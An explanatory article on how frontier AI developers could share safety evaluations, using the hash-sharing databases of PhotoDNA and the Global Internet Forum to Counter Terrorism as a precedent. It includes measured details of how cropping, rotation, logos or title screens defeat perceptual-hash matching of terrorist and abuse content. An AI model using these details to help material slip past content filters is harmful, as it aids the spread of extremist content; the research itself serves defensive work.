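# Shared safety evaluations among AI developers: the Frontier Model Forum and the precedent of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

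## What an evaluation consists of and which parts can be shared

A safety evaluation tests an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous abilities. It is shared when more than one frontier developer uses it, or when its results, methods or software pass from one developer to another. Frontier developers are companies that train models among the most capable of their time. They test new models for abilities such as helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and they mostly use in-house tests that outsiders never see.

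AI developers have tried to pool this work through industry bodies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit for frontier AI safety and security, in July 2023, and by late 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a standards authority as well. Internet platforms set a precedent by sharing databases of digital fingerprints of child abuse images and terrorist content. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs the database for terrorist content. A fingerprint is a short string that a platform can use without changing it, whereas an evaluation has several parts, and a company can share some and keep the rest.

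### The parts of an evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) defines evaluations as structured tests of what a model can do in a given domain. In an invented, harmless example, a developer wants to know whether its model could coach a beginner through practical laboratory problems, so it pays experienced technicians to write 100 questions about everyday mishaps. In one question, a student runs a gel, a slab of jelly that sorts DNA fragments by size, and sees no bands, even in the lane that holds a ready-made size marker. The model has to say what she should check. The reference answer is the stain and the electric current, because a bad sample would not have made the marker's bands disappear too.

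The test set consists of questions and their reference answers. The harness is the software that sends each question to the model, supplies any tools the test allows and records the replies. A grader then decides whether each reply matches the reference answer. The grader may be a person, a few lines of code or a second AI model working from written criteria. If it is a model, someone has to check a sample of its grades against human grades.

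Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it tools such as a command line or the internet, picking the best of several attempts, and having copies of the model criticise each other's answers. The institute cites research estimating that such techniques improve performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

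The threshold is the score at which the developer has committed in advance to act. Suppose the technicians take the test themselves and average 75, and the developer sets its threshold there. The FMF report describes expert performance as a natural reference point, because as long as a novice with the model's help stays well below expert level, the developer can argue that the novice still lacks the practical skill to cause serious harm. If the score were above the threshold, the developer would add safeguards or move to a more expensive study, for instance one in which novices attempt a sequence of laboratory tasks with and without the model. The result is the score together with a record of how the testers obtained it.

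### One model, several scores

The record of a run matters as much as its score. Suppose that in the first run of the troubleshooting test, the harness cuts off every reply after 300 words. On 13 questions the model is still working through possible causes at that point, so the grader finds no answer, and the model scores 58. A colleague lifts the limit and the score rises to 71. The team then lets the model consult equipment manuals, tells it to list possible causes before choosing one, and takes its most common answer from five attempts. The score rises to 83. The model is the same in all three runs, but only the third score is above the threshold of 75.

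Chance adds further uncertainty. A score of 71 on 100 questions has a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 / 100), or about 9 points either way, so the second run cannot show which side of the threshold the model is on. The 83 is suspect for a different reason if the team tuned its prompts on the same questions used for the reported score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government testing bodies in ten jurisdictions, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this one of the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends setting aside a handful of questions for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% that nobody looks at until the final run. With 100 questions, that leaves perhaps 25 for the final score, with a margin of roughly 16 points. A developer that wants both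 thorough elicitation and a precise answer needs a much larger test set than this one.

Gaps as large as the invented ones occur in practice. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, cite LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model with published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge test. The difference came from the harness. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a 56-point spread caused solely by the wording of the prompt template and how the software extracted the answer. In this extreme case, the template and scoring method were incompatible. Three compatible set-ups still differed by 2 points, and a similar comparison on two other model families gave gaps of 12.6 and 1.6 points, for reasons the study did not isolate.

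The harness matters more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools, because it also controls what the model remembers and when it stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Anthropic's own harness (55.4%) than in a standard one (45.9%), while the six leading models, all in the standard harness, were within 4.9 points of one another. This is a position paper that collects striking cases, but a controlled comparison, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), found something similar. One model's accuracy on a set of assistant tasks ranged from 56% to 84% when only the harness changed. The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different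 harnesses agree on the ranking of models and found 0.852 for one benchmark and 0.151 for another, where a higher figure means closer agreement. The lower estimate is very uncertain.

Two recent measurements of the same model show why nobody can simply declare one harness correct. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on a set of puzzle games unrelated to safety. Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort in a standard harness, which treats every company's models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 98.6% at the same effort in a second harness, which preserved its private reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. At low effort, its score fell to 17.5% in the standard harness but barely changed in the second. OpenAI had already criticized the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our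 scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that the same two changes raised an earlier model's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. A company testing its own product has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's later tests also found higher scores with these changes.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores, reasoning that they measure different things. The same is true of safety tests. A developer worried about misuse needs the higher score, because a determined criminal will use whatever works, but a comparison between two companies' models requires similar test conditions. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science sensibly recommends always grading all answers by the same criteria, but letting the purpose of the test decide how strictly to standardise the prompts and settings that produce them.

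### What developers could share

Developers can share any of these parts separately, and they can also share access to the model under test.

| What the giver shares | What the recipient gains | What the giver risks |
|---|---|---|
| Results: scores, settings, logs of individual answers | A reference point for its own models, and early warning of a new dangerous ability | Bad publicity or regulatory attention; rivals learn where the model is weak; full logs expose the questions |
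| Methods: how to choose tasks, elicit performance and set thresholds | Less trial and error, and results that others can interpret | Loss of know-how, since a technique that elicits a dangerous ability may also improve a product |
| Software: the harness and automatic graders | The same procedure without the cost of rebuilding it | Upkeep for other people's benefit; exposure of internal systems and of loopholes in the grading |
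| Test sets: questions and reference answers | Expert-written questions it can put to its own models | Contamination, if the questions reach training data; an information hazard, if they would help a wrongdoer; a free gift to competitors |
| Access to the model | The chance to run its own tests and find what the developer missed | Leaks about an unreleased product, theft of trade secrets, misuse of a version without safeguards |

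Results are the easiest part to share, but they are easy to misread without the settings that produced them. Batzner and colleagues built a common format and a public repository for results. By 2026 the repository covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, and they had to reconcile 31 ways of reporting a score. Each record states who ran the test, on which model, through which service and with what settings, and it can include the individual answers. From such a record of the troubleshooting test, a rival could see that the 58 came from a word limit.

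A fair amount about evaluation methods is already public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists papers on thresholds, capability assessments and the components of safety frameworks. These papers describe general practice, but the details of specific tests are harder to share. An outsider who wants to repeat a developer's test needs the exact prompts and scoring rules, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that perfect reproduction may be infeasible where the techniques reveal sensitive information or rely on company-sensitive intellectual property. Sharing the software that runs the tests raises fewer of these concerns if the test questions are left out. The AI Security Institute released its evaluation harness, Inspect, as open-source code in April 2024, and anyone can load a private test set into it.

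A test set can also serve several developers without any of them holding it. Defense One (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has set up a voluntary programme that supplies blind data and common metrics and scoring. The programme begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety rather than with weapons or cyberattacks, but the arrangement would suit the troubleshooting test well. A trusted party would hold the technicians' questions, and every developer would submit its model to the same test.

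Giving outsiders access to a model reveals more than sharing any other part of an evaluation, and developers can give different degrees of access. Released models refuse many dangerous requests, so an outsider who tests one may learn more about its refusals than about its underlying ability. Developers therefore maintain what the Frontier Model Forum calls low-refusal models, which have reduced safety restrictions and exist only for assessment. An outside tester would learn the most from these models, but they are also the ones developers have the most reason not to share.

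### The case for pooling

Suppose *n* developers each need a test that costs *B* to build and *R* to run on one developer's models. If they work separately, they spend *n*(*B* + *R*) in total. If they build one test together, with a coordination cost *C* for lawyers, meetings and secure storage, they spend *B* + *C* + *nR*. Pooling therefore saves (*n* − 1)*B* − *C*, which is positive whenever coordination costs less than building the other *n* − 1 tests.

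Public figures for *B* are rare. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that writing and validating GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks across 44 occupations, cost $566,296. This is an outside, back-of-the-envelope estimate, given with low-to-medium confidence. GDPval is not a safety test, but like safety tests it depends on paid experts. At that price, four developers working separately would spend about $2.27 million on writing questions, and a shared test would save them about $1.7 million, minus the cost of coordination. The same paper also reports generating a synthetic alternative for under $1,000, though it acknowledges that GDPval's data may still be better. If models learn to write good safety questions, *B* will fall and sharing a test will save much less.

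Coordination costs depend on who organises the sharing. If each pair of developers negotiates its own agreement at a cost *c*, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, and the saving becomes (*n* − 1)(*B* − *cn*/2), which is negative once *n* exceeds 2*B*/*c*. A central body needs only one agreement per member. Pooling does not reduce *R*, because every developer still has to run the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks has held steady or risen even as the price of a given level of performance has fallen. ARC Prize's run of Astra in the standard harness at maximum effort cost $26,098.

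Developers also have to pay for *B* repeatedly, because models outgrow a test or are trained on its contents. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that each replacement will cost more than the last, since fewer and fewer people can write questions that a frontier model fails. These people need years of practice in their field, so spending more cannot quickly increase their number. If five companies each look for virologists with security clearance and an interest in AI, they will mostly compete for the same people. Sharing should save the most on studies with human participants. The FMF calls these studies extremely resource-intensive and suggests running them occasionally to gauge the risk from AI models in general, rather than for every release.

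Sharing also makes results easier to compare. The FMF acknowledges that developers may run and score the same benchmark inconsistently. If one company's model scored 71 on the troubleshooting test and another's scored 76, the gap could be due entirely to different graders. With a common test set, grader and record of settings, a regulator or a rival could tell whether the models themselves differed.

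However, if developers all use the same tests, they can all miss the same dangerous ability. Each company also benefits from its rivals' work, so it has a reason to let them pay for the experts.

### Who could run a shared test

An industry body answers to the companies that fund it. The current example is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), whose three mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance research, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information with each other. Its members know their own models better than anyone else and can agree among themselves on what to share, but they also have a common interest in tests that they can pass.

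A government testing institute answers to ministers or officials, who may add expertise and classified knowledge that no company has. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI has worked with leading American AI organisations to evaluate frontier models, and in January 2026 it drew on that experience for voluntary draft guidance on running and reporting such tests.

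Independent organisations also run evaluations. ARC Prize writes its own tests, sets the conditions and publishes scores for different companies' models, though it measures puzzle-solving rather than danger. METR plays a comparable part in safety testing, and the FMF cites its research-engineering tasks as an example of how to test for autonomous research ability. The FMF says few organisations can do this work to the standard that frontier models require. Those that can still depend on developers for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who can use their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats.

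## Shared databases of banned images and terrorist content, 2009–2019

Internet platforms had to decide who should run a shared safety resource years before AI developers did, and they settled on two arrangements. For images of child sexual abuse, a non-profit organisation reviews the material and gives companies digital fingerprints, or hashes, which software computes from the files. For terrorist content, the companies contribute the hashes themselves. One property a hash needs for this purpose, according to Farid's *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (2021), is that nobody can practically rebuild the picture from it, so organisations can exchange hashes of illegal images without passing on the images.

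### PhotoDNA and images of child abuse

In December 2009, Microsoft donated an image-matching program called PhotoDNA to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit that collects reports of child abuse material. Microsoft Research had created the program, and Hany Farid, a digital imaging specialist then at Dartmouth College, had helped refine it. According to Microsoft (2009), NCMEC's staff were reviewing 250,000 images and videos a week. Many of the same pictures appeared repeatedly in different investigations, and someone had to look at them each time.

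Microsoft (2009) explained that NCMEC would compute a signature for each known image and give the signatures to online services, which would search their own systems for copies and remove them. The list began with only images of the most severe abuse of young children, so companies had little reason to disagree about what belonged on it.

Many services automatically resize photos when users post them, so PhotoDNA had to recognize resized copies. Microsoft's *Tackling Proliferation of Child Abuse Material with PhotoDNA* (2013) outlines the method. The software converts a picture to black and white, scales it to a standard size, divides it into squares and gives each square a number for its shading. Together, the numbers form the picture's signature. The Washington Times (2010) reported that Farid, who co-developed PhotoDNA, claimed at a press briefing that it detected about 98% of copies,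 with fewer than one false match in a billion. These figures did not come from an outside test.

The program was free, but the largest companies took years to adopt it. Farid writes that Microsoft deployed it in 2009, Facebook in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google only in 2016. (NCMEC's president announced Facebook's adoption in May 2011, in Allen (2011), *Facebook to Use Microsoft's PhotoDNA Technology to Combat Child Exploitation*.) Microsoft (2015) reported that more than 100 companies were using the program by December 2015.

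Farid measures PhotoDNA's success by the number of reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which rose from just over 100,000 in 2010 to over 20 million in 2020. NCMEC considers hashing tools a major contributor to the increase. A report shows that a platform found banned material, but it doesn't show that less of it was circulating. A single report may also cover hundreds of files. Facebook's services sent over 20 million of the roughly 21 million reports in 2020. Other companies had access to the same tool, so they either had far less to find or searched far less thoroughly.

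### Exact and perceptual hashes

Investigators used hashes before PhotoDNA, but those hashes could match only identical files. MD5, a common exact hash, turns any file into 128 bits, usually written as 32 characters. Farid gives the MD5 hashes of two text files that are identical except that one has a capital A where the other has a small a. The first hash begins 7b2cc72c and the second 6df033f2, and the remaining characters are just as different. Changing one pixel of a picture changes its hash just as much. An exact match is therefore almost certainly correct, but anyone can avoid one by saving the picture in another format.

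A perceptual hash changes only slightly when a picture is altered but still looks much the same. For example, software might shrink a photograph of a lighthouse to a grid of 16 grey squares, then write 1 for each of the eight brightest and 0 for each of the eight darkest, producing the hash 1100 1010 0110 0101.

Someone adds a small logo to the photograph and posts it again, and the new hash is 1100 1010 0110 0011. It differs from the original hash only in the second and third bits of the last group. The number of differing bits, here 2, is called the Hamming distance. A platform treats two pictures as a match if their distance is no greater than a threshold it sets.

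Two more pictures then arrive: a heavily cropped copy of the lighthouse photograph and an unrelated one of a white church tower against a similar sky.

| Uploaded picture | Hash | Differing bits | Threshold 2 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse with logo | 1100 1010 0110 0011 | 2 | match | match | match |
| Church tower | 1100 1001 0110 1001 | 4 | no match | false match | false match |
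| Cropped lighthouse | 1001 1010 1100 0011 | 6 | miss | miss | match |

No threshold gives the right answer for all three images. At a threshold of 2, the platform misses the cropped copy, and at 6 it finds both copies but also flags the church. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology*, by the British communications regulator Ofcom, explains that these hashes compare images rather than the things in them, so very similar pictures of different objects can match.

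Sixteen bits are also far too few to tell pictures apart reliably. If every bit were a coin toss, two unrelated pictures would differ in 4 bits or fewer about 4% of the time. Farid considers even one false match in 10,000 untenable on a major platform, since that rate would produce 100,000 false matches in a billion uploads.

Facebook (now Meta) released PDQ, a 256-bit image hash, as open-source software in August 2019. The software reduces a picture to a 16 × 16 grid of values that describe its broad patterns of light and dark, then writes 1 for each value above the median and 0 for the rest. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) reports that PDQ's developers recommend treating two hashes as a confident match if they differ in 30 bits or fewer. A software package on pkg.go.dev gives a threshold of 31, quoted from PDQ's documentation. The difference hardly matters, because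 good-quality pictures yield hashes with equal numbers of ones and zeros, and two such hashes always differ in an even number of bits, so never in exactly 31.

Two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 of the 256 bits. If the bits were coin tosses, the standard deviation would be 8, and the threshold would be more than 12 standard deviations below the average. Chance alone would practically never produce a false match, so the danger comes from pictures that resemble each other, like the lighthouse and the church.

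Dalins and colleagues at the Australian Federal Police and Monash University tested PDQ on 225,887 images from ten police investigations. They altered each image and measured how much its hash changed. After a change of file format, 99.96% of the images were still within the threshold for a match, as were most images with added text. Adding a large opaque logo in the corner pushed just over half of the copies past the threshold. Cropping away less than 5% of the picture was enough to exceed it, as was rotating the picture by more than about 5 degrees.

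The software can also compute extra hashes for rotated and mirrored versions of a picture. Even with these, the closest hash was still about 57 bits away from a cropped copy's hash on average. To match cropped copies, the police would have had to raise the threshold to nearly 60, which would have caused more false matches and slower searches.

### The 2016 agreement and the founding of GIFCT

On 5 December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced that they would share hashes of terrorist images and videos, as Kokalitcheva (2016) reported in *Big Social Media Companies Team Up to Combat Terrorist Content*. Their joint statement, Google's *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online*, limits the database to "the most extreme and egregious" material that a company has already removed from its service. The companies chose this material because it was the most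 likely to break all four companies' rules. A Facebook spokeswoman said the programme would begin in early 2017, according to DW's *Facebook, Microsoft to curb extremist content* (2016).

The same four companies agreed on the database in 2016 and founded GIFCT in 2017, though Farid dates the founding to 2016. The forum was meant to promote technical cooperation, support research and help smaller platforms, which could use hashes of material that larger companies had found.

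GIFCT describes how the database works today. Suppose a moderator at a video platform finds a recruitment film made by a group on the United Nations sanctions list.

1. The platform removes the film and computes its hash.
2. The moderator adds labels for the type of content, the group that made it and the behaviour it shows.
3. The platform uploads the hash and labels to the database. It sends neither the film nor any information about the user who posted it.
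4. Another member queries the database and finds that one of its own users' uploads matches the hash.
5. A reviewer at the second company watches the upload and decides, under that company's rules, whether to remove it.
6. The reviewer can tell the other members whether the labels were accurate and whether the film belonged in the database.

The database can hold both exact and perceptual hashes. Searches need not become much slower as it grows. Farid explains that with a suitable data structure, doubling the number of hashes adds only one comparison to each search.

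Members do not need to agree on a definition of terrorism. Under the 2016 statement, a match does not lead to automatic removal, and each company keeps its own appeals process. Facebook's *Get Started with ThreatExchange*, a guide to its own system for exchanging such signals, likewise rules out using them to coordinate what companies remove. This independence matters more for terrorist content than for child abuse images, because the same clip of an attack may appear in propaganda, a news report or a post condemning the attack.

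It also leaves room for mistakes when items are added. Farid reports the objection that terrorism is harder to define than child abuse, and replies that outsiders can at least audit a hash database. At the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, three independent experts check each item before its hash enters the database. The four companies' statement describes no such check and lets each company decide what to contribute.

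A shared database also has no effect unless members check uploads against it properly. In early 2018 the Counter Extremism Project, which had its own hashing software, spent twelve weeks searching YouTube for copies of 229 ISIS videos that had already been found to break the site's rules. Farid reports that the project found 1,348 uploads from 278 accounts, with 163,391 views. He concludes that YouTube was failing to scan for known material. The study cannot show what share of copies YouTube blocked, because blocked uploads never appeared in the search, but it shows that a founding member of the database was still letting known videos through.

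### The Christchurch attack

In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. The broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and no viewer reported it until 12 minutes after it ended, 29 minutes after it began. The original had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it, and by then a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy.

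Hash matching could not have stopped the broadcast, since no one had yet identified the video. Facebook's AI systems for detecting new violent material also missed it. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) explains that such systems need thousands of examples to learn from, and that footage of this kind was rare. Once Facebook knew about the video, it hashed the original and began to block matching uploads.

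In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked more than 1.2 million, or about four in five, at upload before anyone could see them, and took down the other 300,000 or so after users had posted them. The share of all copies blocked at upload must have been lower, because the total leaves out any that Facebook missed. Farid adds that it remains unclear how long the 300,000 stayed online or how many people watched them. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* cites a later Facebook total of 4.5 million pieces of content, but that figure covers all material related to the attack rather than copies removed on the first day.

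Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. According to Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*, the company shared them with other GIFCT members through the database, along with web addresses and an explanation of how it was applying its rules. Other platforms needed the help because people were trying to upload the video there too. YouTube faced up to one upload attempt per second, according to Farid.

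Rosen gives two reasons why altered copies escaped detection. One group of users worked together to upload versions edited to avoid it. A much broader group unintentionally made the video harder to match by filming a television with a phone, recording a computer screen or recutting the footage for a website. Some of these people supported the killer, while others were curious or wanted to condemn him. Many of the copies came from a screen recording with a browser's bookmarks toolbar visible.

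The Australian tests help explain the difficulty, although Rosen does not name the hash that Facebook used that day. A toolbar shifts the picture within the frame, and a phone pointed at a television can tilt or crop it. Dalins and colleagues also tested TMK+PDQF, Facebook's hash for videos, which samples 15 frames a second and combines their hashes into one. Videos still matched after their format changed or their quality dropped. Removing more than a fifth of the picture made a match unlikely, and adding a five-second title screen sharply reduced matches. The testers regarded cropping and rotation as ways to avoid detection, but ordinary users sharing the Christchurch video made similar changes by accident.

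Facebook's engineers found some of the remaining copies by their soundtrack, which often survived when the picture had changed too much to match. Rosen also notes that the company's earlier success had come mostly with official propaganda from groups such as ISIS. That material circulated among committed followers, and mainstream broadcasters did not show it again. The Christchurch video spread much further and changed form much more often, so the earlier results were a poor guide to how well matching would work on it.

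### What changed after Christchurch

Two months after the attack, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, launched the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Farid lists 48 countries as supporters, along with Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. The United States declined to attend the launch summit but joined in 2021. Hash sharing could meet only part of the pledge's goal, because it finds copies of known material and cannot recognise footage of a new attack.

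The attack also exposed a gap in GIFCT's rules. The database originally covered images and videos made by organisations on the United Nations sanctions list, which left out footage by an attacker who belonged to none of them. In 2019 GIFCT extended the criteria to material that attackers record or stream during their violence. It also adopted its first incident protocol, a procedure for members to coordinate while such footage is spreading. Facebook began experimenting with systematically sharing web addresses as well as hashes, because a link can lead people to a video that a platform has already removed from its own pages.

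In August 2019 Facebook released PDQ and TMK+PDQF as open-source software. Two companies can compare perceptual hashes only if they compute them the same way, and PhotoDNA's licence largely restricted it to organisations dealing with child abuse material. In *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, Davis and Rosen (2019) present the release as a way for smaller developers to identify abusive content and for separate hash-sharing systems to work together. Farid warns that open code also makes it easier to work out which alterations will defeat a hash. He suggests using several hashes with different weaknesses, because an alteration that defeats one may not defeat another.

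## The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism as an independent body, 2019–2026

After the Christchurch attack, GIFCT's founders decided to turn their consortium into an organisation with its own staff. HSToday's *Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter, YouTube Overhaul Counterterrorism Efforts for Christchurch Call* describes their 2019 plan, which provided for an executive director and an independent committee that included governments and international bodies and would oversee GIFCT's governance. GIFCT began operating as an independent non-profit in 2020. The committee only gives advice, and the companies on the board make the decisions.

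### Board, staff and money

Nicholas Rasmussen, a former director of the US National Counterterrorism Center, became GIFCT's first executive director in 2020. In *HRIA Response Letter by Nick Rasmussen*, Rasmussen (2021) recalls spending six months in online meetings with companies, governments, academics and civil society groups. According to GIFCT (2022), its staff did not finish taking over management of the hash database from the member companies until that year. Naureen Chowdhury Fink has since succeeded Rasmussen.

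Only founding companies sat on the board until the end of 2025. In 2024, the rules in GIFCT's *Who We Are* already reserved at least one rotating seat for the wider membership, but GIFCT's board lists from that period name only founders. GIFCT (2025) announced that the members had elected the chat service Discord and Amazon's livestreaming service Twitch to the board for 2026.

X, formerly Twitter, has lost or given up its seat on GIFCT's board. A GIFCT text from the summer of 2024, reprinted in the Press Council of South Africa's *New Strategic Plan a ‘roadmap’ for Big Tech-governed counter terrorism Forum*, lists X on the board with Meta, Microsoft and YouTube. In August 2024, Khaleej Times relayed a Sunday Times report that GIFCT members thought X's seat undermined the group's credibility because Hamas was posting on the platform. GIFCT's annual report for 2024, published in July 2025,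 lists only the other three founders on the board. It gives no date or reason for the change, so a link with the members' complaint is plausible but unproven. X remained a member of GIFCT, since the same report includes it among the members that use the hash database or are connecting to it.

Most members of the advisory committee come from civil society, and the rest come from governments and intergovernmental bodies. GIFCT admits a government to the committee only if it belongs to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states committed to human rights online, and never lets a government representative serve as chair. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, Fink lists the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union, the Netherlands and Australia among those that have taken turns on the committee. The chair attends board meetings but has no vote.

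Members fund GIFCT through voluntary contributions, and the suggested amounts depend on their revenue. In 2024 they gave $3.21 million, and GIFCT spent $3.31 million. The top tier starts at $750,000, so at most four companies can have given that much. If the three founding companies on the board each gave at least $750,000, they supplied at least 70% of that year's contributions.

GIFCT spent $183,753, less than 6% of its budget, directly on incident response and the hash database. It spent more than twice as much on the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), a research network based at King's College London. The largest item, "member support", may include some of the staff time spent on the database, and the members themselves pay for finding, reviewing and hashing the material.

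### Who can join, and why an AI developer might

An applicant must publicly prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity on its service and be able to handle users' reports and appeals. It must also publish regular transparency reports, commit to the UN's principles on business and human rights, show interest in new technical tools and support civil society groups that challenge extremism. Outside partners coached applicants through these requirements until GIFCT took over the work in 2025. In 2024, four platforms working towards membership published their first transparency report, four made a human rights commitment and two improved their policies on terrorism.

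Membership grew slowly at first. Dropbox, Amazon, LinkedIn and WhatsApp joined in 2019, according to GIFCT's *About Our Leadership*. LinkedIn and WhatsApp belonged to GIFCT founders Microsoft and Facebook. GIFCT had 22 members at the end of 2022 and 33 at the end of 2024. The count still includes services with a common owner, such as Facebook and Instagram.

GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports a record seven new members: Anthropic, SoundCloud, Roblox, TikTok, GitHub, Snap and 4D Hype. Fink put total membership at nearly 40 companies in GIFCT's review of the year, *2025* (2025).

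Anthropic develops the Claude models and runs no social network. Google, Meta and Microsoft also train AI models, but they already belonged to GIFCT as owners of large platforms. In its reviews of 2025, GIFCT welcomed its new members for extending its reach into AI and other fields, but it did not say why Anthropic joined or whether Anthropic uses the hash database.

An AI developer might join GIFCT for the general benefits of membership. Members receive alerts about attacks, briefings from specialists and access to Compass, a private portal with guidebooks and intelligence bulletins. GNET's researchers also look for extremists misusing members' services. In 2024, 62 of their articles described attempts to exploit a member platform, and GIFCT passed the findings to the companies concerned. GNET has also published work on AI-generated news broadcasts for ISIS and on extremist music made with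 AI, which would help a developer recognise requests for such material.

Anthropic also joined in a year when AI was one of GIFCT's three working group themes. A second group, the Investigators Community of Practice, brought together member companies' staff who investigate abuse and respond to incidents. An AI developer's investigators could learn there what happens to propaganda after it reaches the platforms. The hash database is probably less useful to them because, although it can recognise a known image or PDF that a user uploads to a chatbot, it cannot recognise propaganda that the chatbot has just written.

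### What members can add, and how they can object

The original rule limited the database to groups on the UN sanctions list, which covers al-Qaeda and ISIS. *Human Rights Assessment* (Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan, 2021) says this rule potentially discriminated against Muslims and missed much of the terrorism inspired by other ideologies. GIFCT had commissioned the assessment from BSR, a business network and consultancy, to examine its own effect on human rights.

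GIFCT expanded its hash-sharing database to cover attackers' own footage in 2019. After consulting experts and members in 2021 about expanding it further, GIFCT included attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda such as PDF publications, and web addresses that lead to eligible material. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps smaller platforms, supplies hashes of these addresses for groups on the UN sanctions list and for attacks that have triggered hash sharing.

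These additions widened the rules much more than they changed the contents. GIFCT counted about 200 distinct PDF texts in both 2022 and 2024, alongside hundreds of thousands of images and videos.

A member can now justify adding a hash by linking the material to a group on the UN list, naming the terrorist behaviour it shows, or tying it to a particular attack. About 91% of hashes had a behaviour label at the end of 2024. Of these labels, 76% were for glorifying terrorist acts, 17% for graphic violence, 5% for recruitment and instruction, and 2% for imminent, credible threats.

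Suppose one platform hashes a clip of a militant's speech and labels it as glorification. A second platform finds the same clip in a documentary about the militant's group. Its reviewer leaves the documentary up and records in the database that the label is wrong or that the clip does not belong in it. GIFCT and the other participating members can see the objection, but the objection does not delete the hash. The first platform can review its entry and decide whether to withdraw it.

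Members rarely give feedback on hashes. About 2% of hashes had feedback at the end of 2024, and nearly all of it agreed with the original entry. This could mean that the entries are accurate or that members seldom check them. GIFCT plans to find out what keeps members from giving feedback, which makes the high rate of agreement weak evidence of accuracy.

A hash becomes harder to check over time because each company has its own limit on how long it keeps removed material. Once a company deletes the original, its reviewers have nothing to compare with the label. GIFCT lists this as a reason a member may choose to withdraw a hash. If the member does not withdraw it, the entry remains even though the member can no longer verify it.

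### Responding to an attack

The Incident Response Framework grew out of the protocol that GIFCT adopted in 2019, the Content Incident Protocol. GIFCT sends members news of attacks through a central channel if the attackers' own material could spread online. In 2021 it was still exploring a second tier below the protocol, but by 2024 it could activate one of three responses:

| Response | Activations by end of 2024 | Typical case | New hashes under a label for the attack |
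|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 11 | Moscow, March 2024 | no |
| Content Incident | 2 | Attackers released a video of a killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022 | yes |
| Content Incident Protocol | 8 | A gunman livestreamed his attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 | yes |

GIFCT reports that all eight activations of the full protocol followed a livestream. GIFCT holds a debriefing with governments and civil society groups after each one, and in 2024 it also began sending members an intelligence bulletin after activations.

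The protocol had a high threshold. Allison-Hope and colleagues noted in 2021 that GIFCT had declared it in only two of more than 100 potential cases, although companies also shared information about attacks that did not qualify. By the end of 2022, they had exchanged information about more than 306 violent events and online developments in 44 countries.

In 2025 GIFCT revised the framework after an independent review and a working group of companies, officials and outside experts. It describes the new version as simpler and more flexible, with better communication and more support tailored to each member. Its summaries do not include the new thresholds. Activations doubled from seven in 2024 to 14 in 2025. GIFCT attributes the increase to terrorist activity, but a more flexible procedure could also have raised the number.

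The database shows how much attack footage members have hashed, which may indicate how long the footage stays in circulation. At the end of 2024, about 13% of all hashes had an incident label. Of these, 40% (roughly 120,000) were linked to the Udaipur killing and 31% (roughly 90,000) to Christchurch.

### The size of the database

GIFCT's report for 2024 has the most recent published breakdown of the database. The summary of the 2025 report updates the numbers of members and activations but gives no total for hashes.

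| | 2022 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | 2.1 million | 2.3 million |
| Distinct items | 370,000 | 408,000 |
| Distinct images | 280,000 | 330,000 |
| Distinct videos | 90,000 | 78,000 |
| Distinct PDF texts | 200 | 200 |
| Members | 22 | 33 |

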